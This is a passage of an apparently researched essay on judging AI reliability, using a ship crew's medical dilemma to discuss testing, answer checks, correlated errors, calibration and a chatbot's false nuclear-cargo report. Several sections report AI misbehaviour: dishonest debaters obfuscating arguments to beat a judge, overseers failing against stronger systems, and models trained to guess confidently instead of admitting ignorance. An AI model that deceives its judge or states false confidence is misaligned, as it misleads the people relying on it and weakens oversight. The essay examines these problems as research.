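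No tester would have thought to score the model separately on problems containing the fraction two-sevenths. Someone with such a problem would face a much higher risk of error than they would expect from the model's excellent overall score. The same could happen with an unusual combination of symptoms, so scoring each kind of question separately reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Choosing the test questions

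Zhao compares two kinds of testing to driving practice and a driving exam. An instructor makes the learner repeat difficult manoeuvres to find and correct weaknesses, while an examiner assesses how the learner will drive on ordinary roads. A set of the hardest medical questions similarly helps developers find and correct an AI's weaknesses, but its score does not show how often a crew would get a wrong answer.

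Counting the faults that testers find is no substitute for measuring how often a system fails, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites the engineer Edward Adams's study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

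The test cases therefore have to resemble the mix of cases that crews will meet, including how common each kind is. Suppose the assistant misses one in ten patients who need a surgeon and is always right about the others. If 10 of 100 test patients need a surgeon, it recommends the antibiotic 91 times and is wrong once, an error rate of 1.1%. But sailors may put up with mild pain and ask only when it is bad. If 50 of 100 patients on ships need a surgeon, the same assistant recommends the antibiotic 55 times and is wrong five times, an error rate of one in eleven, which is exactly the crew member's limit.

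A model's accuracy can also depend on how the prompt is written. Zhao reports research by Melanie Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's layout, but not its meaning, altered the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. A test for ships should include descriptions typed by tired people without medical training, because tidy summaries written by doctors might give a very different score.

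Rewording the same cases does not create more independent tests, however. If testers write ten versions of each of 30 cases, and the assistant gets either all ten right or all ten wrong, they have evidence from only 30 tests, which gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate. Counting all 300 versions as separate tests would wrongly lower that bound to 1%. Earlier messages can also affect later answers. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their method to tasks that each start in a new chat with no memory of previous ones. A score from such tests may not apply to later messages in a long chat.

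Finally, the assistant must not have been trained on the test questions, or it may score well by repeating memorised answers. Testers can reduce this risk by writing new questions, keeping them unpublished, or using cases that doctors recorded after the model's training ended. They can also change the details of published questions. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which leading models solved nearly all of a well-known set of maths problems but did worse on altered versions. Testing a copy of the model on the testers' own computer also avoids sending the questions to the developer.

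### Testing again when the model changes

A test score applies to the version that the testers examined. For Zhao, that version includes the underlying model, its standing instructions, any documents it looks up, and the filters on its replies. A change to any of these, or to who uses the assistant, may require new tests. He cites research that found ChatGPT's behaviour differed substantially between versions only months apart.

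An update meant to correct a mistake can introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini argue that when failure would be dangerous, people can be confident in a repaired program only after it has run for a long time without failing. On the strictest reading, the count of clean tests goes back to zero after every update. An online assistant that changes every few weeks would have to start its tests over each time. The assistant on the ship's own computer stays the same until someone updates it, so the company could test a version thoroughly in port and then leave it unchanged.

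A more efficient approach is to run the old and new versions on the same questions and look only at those where the results differ. Suppose the new version corrects eight of the old version's mistakes but gets two questions wrong that the old one got right. If neither version were better, each difference would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time, so the improvement might well be luck. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which sets out testing rules for companies' AI agents, uses this kind of paired comparison and forbids dropping a failed test case to get a new version approved.

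A model can also give different answers to the same question. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* therefore runs each case several times and passes it only if every run succeeds. A case that the model handles correctly 95% of the time would pass all five of five runs about 77% of the time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) instead treats the repeated runs as independent trials and estimates the chance of failure on each. Both methods measure consistency only on the questions in the test, so other questions have to be tested separately.

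### Very low error rates

The number of tests needed grows in proportion to the reliability people want to show, and the most critical systems need more tests than anyone can run. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight-control system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but one failure would still not be enough for a sound estimate.

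Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. If observers start with no useful prior belief about a program and see it run for a certain time without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the same length of time again. Repairing faults during testing does not remove this limit, because the common faults appear first and later repairs improve reliability less. In one system they analysed, the expected running time before the next failure rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

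Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that people use rarely but can test quickly. If the billion-mission system received one input a month instead of ten a second, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would fall to 16 days. A medical assistant on a ship seems to fit this description, since a crew might consult it a few times a year and a computer could put thousands of questions to it overnight.

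Someone has to mark the answers, and Butler and Finelli noted that this can take far longer than running the program. Showing that an assistant is wrong less than once in 100,000 diagnoses takes about 300,000 tests without an error. A doctor who spent five minutes marking each one would need 25,000 hours, or about 12 working years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the problem after two decades and found that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the answer key had become more important as a result. If one in a hundred answers in the key is wrong, testers cannot use it to show that the assistant is wrong less than once in 100,000.

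Kim and colleagues could test for rare mistakes because a computer can write and mark arithmetic problems, though nobody can yet do this so easily for realistic medical cases. Even for arithmetic, they calculated that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value would take ten million runs with ordinary sampling. They reduced the work by a factor of up to 156 by asking more of the questions that tended to cause failures and then correcting for having done so. They found that two models that both scored above 99.9% had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, so one failed more than twice as often as the other.

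### Beating the alternative

Many uses require far less reliability than aircraft do. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

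Because the crew member can divert instead of relying on the assistant, the assistant has to meet the stricter limit. Showing that it does takes 32 tests without an error, which a few doctors with access to hospital records could run. If her only alternative were a guess that is right half the time, five correct answers in a row would be good evidence that the assistant was better, since guessing would do as well only 3% of the time.

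The alternative to using the assistant needs testing as well. The assumption that the crew member is right half the time came from a worked example, and someone with her training and a good printed guide might do better. Testers could give people like her the same cases as the assistant, then count how many only the assistant got right and how many only the people got right. They would also need to record how serious each mistake was.

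A company choosing for a whole fleet has another reason to ask for more than a slightly better average, because identical copies of an assistant may all make the same mistake, while crew members on different ships make different ones. A score from typical cases also may not hold for an unusual one. But if the test cases are like those at sea and the ship uses the version that passed, the crew member has a much better reason to follow the advice than that it sounds right.

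## The case for making each answer easier to check

An assistant that has passed its tests can still be wrong about the sick man on the ship. If it is wrong in one case in 50 and the crews of a large fleet ask it 1,000 such questions, about 20 of the answers will be wrong. The test results cannot show which answers those are, but checking each answer might.

Checking an answer can also be much easier than producing it. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Computer scientists call problems whose solutions are quick to check NP, and most believe that some of them cannot be solved quickly. If an assistant solved such a problem and returned a solution that users could check themselves, they would not need to know its track record to rely on the answer.

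A diagnosis is harder to confirm than a multiplication, but even a crude check could change the crew member's decision. Suppose the assistant recommends the antibiotic in 100 cases and is right in 80. Its 20% error rate is above her limit of one in eleven. If she has a check that passes 90% of the right recommendations and 20% of the wrong ones, 76 will pass. Of those, 72 are right and 4 are wrong, so the chance of error falls to about 5% and she can stay on course. Of the 24 that fail, 16 are wrong, so she should divert.

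The value of a check depends on its pass ratio, which is the share of wrong answers that pass it divided by the share of right answers that pass it. The ratio is 0 for a perfect check, 1 for a useless one, and 0.22 in the example. When the assistant is right 80% of the time, the crew member needs a check with a pass ratio of 0.4 or less to stay on course.

### Why people skip checks they could make

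A check also takes effort, and people may reasonably decide that it is not worth the trouble. In simple terms, a check is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the share of wrong answers the check would catch, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose an engineer thinks an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, would lose an hour by following a wrong one, and has a check that catches 80% of errors. The check saves 2.4 minutes on average, so it is worth making if it takes one minute but not if it takes five.

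Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this kind of cost-benefit account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), which reports five experiments with 731 participants. People solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, explanations did not reduce overreliance, since people could trace the route themselves with little effort. In hard mazes, an explanation that drew the route reduced overreliance, because people could check it by following the line. Offering more money for correct answers also made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers.

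On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking take less effort. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They add that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever form the explanation takes. An assistant might explain that the man's pain is probably a strained muscle because he lifted something heavy yesterday. A doctor might reason the same way, but the crew member cannot check whether that reasoning leads to the right diagnosis.

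The crew member has so much to lose that almost any useful check would be worth the effort. But if she has no check that catches errors, d is zero, and higher stakes don't make checking any more worthwhile.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The assistants that most people use write a paragraph of supporting detail and sometimes add links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how these additions affect people's reliance. In the main experiment, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI called Theta, whose replies the researchers had prepared in advance, answered four questions correctly and four incorrectly. Its replies came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.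 Participants did not learn whether Theta was right.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Pass ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 1.16 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 1.06 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.93 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.96 |

Some of the ratios are above 1 because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible than the right ones. Comparing the rows is therefore more informative than looking at each ratio alone. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which is what a check should do, but the effect was modest.

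Explanations also seem to have satisfied people's curiosity. When a wrong answer came with neither explanation nor sources, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask. With an explanation, only 28% did.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link, while 45 clicked at least one every time they had the chance. When people clicked, they spent about two minutes on the question instead of one. They accepted 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, a pass ratio of 0.77, compared with 1.01 when they had links but did not click. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. They still accepted most of the wrong answers, even though the linked pages were real and mostly accurate. One possible reason is how the researchers chose pages for the wrong answers. They asked a search engine why the wrong answer was correct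 and picked three of the results at random, so some pages may not have contained the fact that settled the question.

Contradictions in the explanations helped people who had no other source reject wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained one. For example, one explanation said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader who knows nothing about Brazil can see that 213 is about half of 430. Participants accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83% when it did not. This result comes from only three questions, and the explanations were short. A contradiction in a long medical reply might be visible only to a doctor, and many wrong answers contain no contradiction.

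The best format depends on how reliable the assistant is. At the acceptance rates in the table, users get more questions right with sources alone if the assistant is right less than about 57% of the time, and with sources plus an explanation if it is right more often than that. If the assistant were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would get 69% of questions right with sources alone, 74% with both, and 90% by copying every answer.

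Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people use ChatGPT itself. Participants answered three questions each, then tried again after making follow-up requests, such as asking ChatGPT to explain its answer step by step or say why it might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases, their final answer stayed the same. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

Another experiment suggests that people do not save their checking for doubtful answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a chatbot that answered three of six questions correctly. Participants could use any other website, and the researchers recorded the pages they visited. Many still accepted wrong answers. Whether they checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, with some checking whatever the question and others trusting the chatbot by default. Participants also agreed with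 wrong answers more often when the chatbot's style was warm and friendly than when it was neutral.

### When a citation does not support the answer

Checking a source helps only if the source is relevant to the claim. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, 2023) examined four AI search engines and found that the cited pages fully supported only about half of the sentences in their answers. About a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they accompanied. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Kevin Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that when GPT-4o with web search answered medical questions, its sources failed to support about 30% of its individual statements. Nearly half of its replies contained at least one such statement. Newer models may cite more accurately, but users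 still have to open the cited page to check whether it supports the claim.

Opening the page doesn't always show whether a claim is true. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which searching online to evaluate news articles made people 18% to 22% more likely to believe false or misleading ones. Someone who searches for the wording of a false claim may mostly find pages that repeat it.

A citation can also be accurate without showing that the answer is right. Suppose the assistant says that the man has a bladder infection and cites a page of the ship's printed guide, which confirms that doctors treat bladder infections with antibiotics. The crew member can check this general rule by reading the page, but the page doesn't show whether this man has a bladder infection, which is where any mistake would lie.

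She can at least open the printed guide. Web links are useless to her while the satellite connection is down, so any sources she is supposed to check have to be on board.

### Asking a second model

Two AI assistants on a ship's computer may agree because they have made the same mistake, so their agreement does not confirm an answer. Users may still treat it as confirmation. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026), 22 people checked statistical claims in an article using an automatic AI check, a chatbot, the original data table and a tool for drawing charts. Their trust in the AI grew when several tools agreed and fell when its outputs were inconsistent. A chart that the reader draws from the original data is better evidence than agreement between two AI tools.

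The value of agreement between two assistants depends on how often they are both wrong in the same case. Suppose the first assistant recommends the antibiotic in 100 cases and is wrong in 20, and a second assistant chooses between the antibiotic and the surgeon in the same cases and is also wrong in 20.

| Cases where both are wrong | Cases where they agree | Chance that the agreed answer is wrong |
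|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68 | 5.9% |
| 8 | 76 | 10.5% |
| 12 | 84 | 14.3% |
| 16 | 92 | 17.4% |
| 20 | 100 | 20.0% |

If the assistants' errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 4 cases (20% of 20), as in the top row, and their agreement would be enough for the crew member to stay on course. But if both are wrong in 12 cases, agreement lowers the chance of error only from 20% to about 14%, and she should still divert. The chance falls below one in eleven only if both are wrong in no more than six cases.

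Adding more assistants does not solve the problem. If every model gets the same 12 cases wrong, a majority vote among a hundred models will also get those 12 wrong.

Models do share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and reported that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. One likely reason is that different companies train their models on much of the same text. Another reason, on the ship, is that both assistants depend on the crew member's description. If she leaves out that the man's belly has gone rigid, neither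 can take it into account.

Yazan and colleagues found more encouraging evidence. In their experiment, people who consulted another AI tended to give more accurate answers, while people who used ordinary web search did not. But the researchers chose their chatbot's wrong answers in advance, so another AI was less likely to repeat them than mistakes the chatbot made on its own. People who consulted another AI may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

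Disagreement is more useful to the crew member than agreement. If two assistants have the same error rate and must choose between the same two answers, each is wrong in half of the cases where they disagree, however much their errors overlap, and a risk that high is a clear reason to divert.

### Two models arguing opposite sides

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two models argue for different answers before a less knowledgeable human judge. Each model tries to persuade the judge and gains by exposing the weakest step in the other's argument, so the judge has to examine only the disputed step. Irving and his colleagues hoped this would favour the truth, because a false answer should contain a flaw that the opponent can point to.

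Early experiments gave this hope some support. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked human judges about a story that only the two debating models could read. The judges chose the correct answer from two options 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. If their mistakes fell evenly on both sides, that is a pass ratio of about 0.14. But the models could quote from the story, and the software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some reliable facts. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics.

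Later work has tested disputes closer to those people meet outside a laboratory. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Those who heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides were 4% to 10% more accurate than those who consulted a single adviser, but human judges were right only about 70% of the time. If their mistakes also fell evenly on both sides, the pass ratio would be about 0.43, just short of what the crew member needs.

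*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) studied how well an overseer can supervise a much more capable system. With a large fixed gap in general ability, the overseer succeeded in about 52% of debate games, and the rate fell further as the gap grew. In the other three kinds of oversight studied, overseers succeeded less than 14% of the time. Even with debate, a judge who is misled almost half the time is a poor safeguard for a medical decision.

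A dishonest debater can also make an argument too complicated to refute by splitting a false claim into many smaller ones in such a way that an honest opponent cannot find a false one in a reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a debate in which one model breaks the claim into parts and a second model estimates how likely each part is to be true, so the second model does not have to locate the exact mistake. Jonah Brown-Cohen and his co-authors proved that an honest debater can then win without needing far more computing power than its opponent, but only if small changes in those estimates do not greatly change the conclusion. The proof does not establish how well human judges would do.

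On the ship, one model might argue for a strained muscle and the other for appendicitis. The crew member cannot use medical reasoning to decide between them, and she may favour whichever side writes better. The cause may also be something neither mentions, such as a kidney stone. The debate would help most if the model arguing for appendicitis gave her something to observe for herself, by telling her to press on the right side of the man's belly and see whether it hurts more when she lets go.

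### Trying the answer on a small scale

Users can test some answers directly. Suppose the ship's fuel pressure is low and the assistant's diagnosis is a blocked filter. The engineer can fit a spare, run the pump for ten minutes in calm water and watch the gauge. If the pressure stays low, the filter was not the whole problem. The gauge reading does not depend on the assistant's answer, and the engineer can undo the test by putting the old filter back. A normal reading is weaker evidence than a low one, because a fault that appears only when the engine is working hard may not show up in calm water.

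Tests on a patient are usually less decisive. Suppose, in an invented example, that 60% of patients who need only the antibiotic have no fever, as do 40% of those who need a surgeon. A normal temperature then has a pass ratio of 0.67, which is too high for the crew member to stay on course. Two independent signs of this strength would lower the ratio to 0.44, and three would lower it to 0.30. In practice, signs of infection often occur together, so three reassuring signs are weaker evidence than this.

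Giving the antibiotic and waiting to see whether the man improves is an unreliable test, because pain can ease for a time after an inflamed appendix bursts, so the most dangerous outcome might look like a success. The ship also moves further from the harbour with every hour of waiting. A trial is safest when a wrong answer would soon produce a visibly different result, while the user can still do something else.

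The crew member also has to be able to interpret the result herself. If she takes the man's temperature and then asks the assistant what it means, she is relying on the assistant again.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported this for CNN, citing four unnamed sources. The other outlets that covered the story relied on CNN's account. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

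According to the Hindustan Times, an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the intelligence more closely. They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo and called off the operation.

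Important details are missing from the news reports. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* says it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. It also says the supposed nuclear cargo was bound for Iran, but The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that CNN did not specify the ship's destination or its real cargo.

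A chatbot had identified the cargo, which was the most useful fact about the report, but the standard format hid it. Military decision-makers are used to treating that format as reliable, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. That habit made sense when an analyst had to go through the evidence and write up a conclusion to produce such a report. AI can now produce a report in the same format without that work, so the format is no longer good evidence that anyone did it. As the finding spread, the format may also have made it look better supported than it was. If several commands read the report and prepared to act, they were all relying on one chatbot answer, so their agreement did not confirm it.

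The check that stopped the operation needed the underlying intelligence, people who could read it, enough time before the boarding, and someone with the authority to call the aircraft back, but it did not need a better model. The analyst had at least the intelligence about the manifest from the start. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has said what checks, if any, were done before the report went out, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

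The cost-benefit account is a plausible explanation for why the check came so late. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* relays officials' complaints that AI is putting analysts under pressure to work faster, along with claims that younger analysts are more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. Checking takes a hurried analyst time now, while most of the harm from a mistake falls on other people later. Officials about to send armed personnel onto a Chinese ship faced a possible loss that was enormous and immediate. But the published accounts do not include what prompted the officials to look again, and it may have been luck.

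We know about this mistake because someone caught it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching them. One remedy would be to require someone to examine the original evidence before any boarding, but that rule would limit what people may do with an AI's answer without making the answer easier to check.

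A report that listed the evidence for each claim, and marked which conclusions came from a chatbot, would have made the check easier. Similarly, if the assistant listed the observations behind its advice to the crew member, such as "no fever" and "belly soft", she could compare them with the man in front of her. She still could not judge the diagnosis, but she would notice if it depended on a temperature that nobody had taken.

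## The case for having the assistant say how sure it is

The crew member knows little about when the assistant tends to be wrong, but the assistant may have some information about this. A doctor who says "I'm certain" or "it could be several things" tells the patient something he could not work out alone. If the assistant reported its confidence as honestly, the crew member could follow the answers it was sure of and divert on the rest, without learning any medicine. Tests on shore give her one error rate for each kind of question, while stated confidence can vary from patient to patient.

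Models do seem to have information about whether their answers are right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models judge fairly well how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. In the Steyvers study, the models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people did after reading the models' explanations.

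### Calibration and the Brier score

An assistant's confidence is calibrated if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence are right, and so on. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to weather forecasting. It rains on about 70% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster predicts a 70% chance of rain.

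A common way to grade stated confidence is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

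Suppose four assistants each answer the same 100 questions and get the same 80 right.

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 | 80 | Yes | 0.160 |
| B | 98% on 50, 62% on 50 | 49 and 31 | Yes | 0.128 |
| C | 99% on all 100 | 80 | No | 0.196 |
| D | 99% on 50, 95% on 50 | 49 and 31 | No | 0.182 |

Assistant A is perfectly calibrated, but it states the same confidence for every answer, so it doesn't help its user tell right answers from wrong ones. She learns only the average error rate, which testers could have told her. Assistant B is also calibrated, but it sorts its answers into a safe half and a doubtful half.

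D has a worse Brier score than A, but it sorts its answers exactly as B does, and only its stated percentages are wrong. Testers who tried D on enough known cases could correct this by posting a note beside the screen for the crew that "95%" means 62%. A similar note that C's "99%" means 80% would correct C's figures but only make it equivalent to A, because no note can make A or C separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number, so a buyer comparing assistants needs to see the two separately.

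### How sure is sure enough

Let p be the chance that an answer is right, B the gain from acting on a right answer, and L the loss from acting on a wrong one, both compared with not acting on it. The expected result of acting is

p × B − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero when

p > L / (L + B)

If the loss from acting on a wrong answer (L) is nine times the benefit from acting on a right one (B), the user should act only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right. An engineer who would save two hours by fitting the right part and lose half an hour by fitting the wrong one should act on any answer that is more than 20% likely to be right.

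For the crew member, acting means staying on course. With B at 1 (for avoiding an unnecessary diversion) and L at 10, her threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. This is equivalent to her limit of one error in eleven.

Suppose the 100 answers in the table all recommend the antibiotic. With A, she never reaches 91% confidence, so she diverts every time. Eighty of those diversions are unnecessary, and her loss is 80. With B, she stays on course in 50 cases and is wrong once, which adds 10 to her loss. She diverts in the other 50, 31 of them unnecessarily, so her total loss is 41. If she takes the figures from C and D at face value, she stays on course every time with either one, including the 20 times when the man needs a surgeon, and her loss is 200. If she uses the testers' notes, D is as good as B, but C is only as good as A. Useful confidence figures can therefore roughly halve her loss, but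 trusting false ones leaves her much worse off than ignoring the assistant would.

### Getting a confidence figure out of a model

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe three ways to estimate a model's confidence. One uses the probability the model assigns to each word as it writes. These probabilities are easy to record on the ship's own computer, but they depend on the wording as well as the content. If the model is equally likely to write "gallstones" or "stones in the gallbladder", the probability of that one diagnosis is split between the two phrases.

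Another way is to have the model state its confidence, in words ("I'm fairly sure") or as a percentage. This needs no special software, and the user can read the result directly. However, the model also generates this statement, which can be wrong in the same way as the answer.

The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a co-author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Any one of them would have looked like a fact, but the disagreement shows that the model was guessing. The ship's computer could put the crew member's question to the assistant 20 times and report how often it recommended a surgeon. This would miss an error that the model makes every time, like the repeated mistakes with two-sevenths in the juggler problem.

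### Why training rewards guessing

Some mistakes begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. An obscure person's birthday follows no pattern that would let a model work it out. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model at the end of this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

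A model could avoid those mistakes by saying "I don't know". Declining to answer because of uncertainty is called abstention, and most tests score it no higher than a wrong answer. Suppose two models both know 60 of 100 answers. One abstains on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets four of them right. The model that guesses scores 64 and the one that abstains scores 60, so a developer who picks the higher score picks the model that gave 36 false answers. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its marking guide an abstention might still score lower than a passable answer containing falsehoods.

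These tests in effect set L to zero, so the threshold L/(L + B) is also zero and any guess is worth making. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match. For a threshold of 90%, a right answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose nine, and "I don't know" would score zero. Testers could then repeat the questions with different thresholds and see whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises.

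Human ratings may push models in the same direction. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people who rate replies during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so a model can score higher by inventing a plausible answer than by admitting ignorance. Two charts that OpenAI published in 2023 fit this account. They show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training, and less so after the later stage that used feedback.

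Researchers disagree about how many false answers better training could prevent. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid false answers on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system with a database and a calculator could answer what it can look up or work out, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would make no false statements but would be of little use for most questions. The crew member needs the assistant to abstain on the questions it would get wrong, and a proof about all possible inputs does not settle whether it will.

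Abstention also applies one threshold to everyone, whereas a stated percentage lets each user apply their own. An assistant that answers only when it is at least 90% sure would suit the crew member quite well, but it would withhold answers from the engineer, who would gain by acting on anything above 20%. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm from a mistake, which varies with the user and the task.

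### What developers ask for and what models do

Developers have written this aim into the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec says that when a question goes beyond the assistant's knowledge, it should "express uncertainty or qualify the answers appropriately". It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution says Claude should be "calibrated and transparent about its own confidence and reasoning".

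OpenAI's ranking doesn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Because a hedged answer could turn out right or wrong, a model needs a threshold for choosing between giving one and giving no answer, and the threshold depends on L and B.

Models released in 2025 did not reliably meet these standards. When OpenAI announced the paper by Kalai and colleagues, it compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult.

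| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, answers more questions correctly. But the newer one is far more useful to someone who cannot check, because when it does answer, it is right 46% of the time, against 24% for o4-mini. Even with a penalty of only one point per mistake, though, both models would score below zero, which is worse than a model that always said "I don't know".

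The confidence percentages that models state have also been unreliable. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very hard academic questions, asked models to give a confidence figure with each answer. Every model in the original paper had a calibration error of more than 70 percentage points, and GPT-5 later had an error of about 50. The exam exaggerates the problem because it excludes questions that leading models could already answer, which leaves many that a model would get confidently wrong. Still, Villavicencio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that current methods of estimating confidence are often overconfident when the answer is wrong.

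### What people do with a confidence label

People respond to stated confidence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants chose an answer, saw advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time, and could then change their answer. The advice came with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident.

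In eight puzzles, the confidence label was high for right advice and low for wrong advice, and participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. In seven others, the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. When right advice came with low confidence, participants who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it. Participants who had started with the right answer abandoned it more often when wrong advice came with high confidence than when it came with low confidence.

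Fregosi and colleagues call the first kind of label "calibrated", but a label that is high for right answers and low for wrong ones shows discrimination. The experiment therefore suggests how much people gain when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but provides little evidence about whether answers labelled 90% should be right 90% of the time. The two sets of puzzles also differed, and everyone saw them in the same order, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles.

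The high and low confidence labels suited the advice in only eight of 15 cases, about what chance would produce, but participants followed them anyway. They rated the advice as slightly more useful when the label suited it (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), which Fregosi and colleagues take as a sign that people partly sensed the difference. The gap between high and low confidence was five times as large (2.48 against 1.87), so the confidence expressed affected ratings much more than whether the label suited the advice.

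### "I'm not sure, but..."

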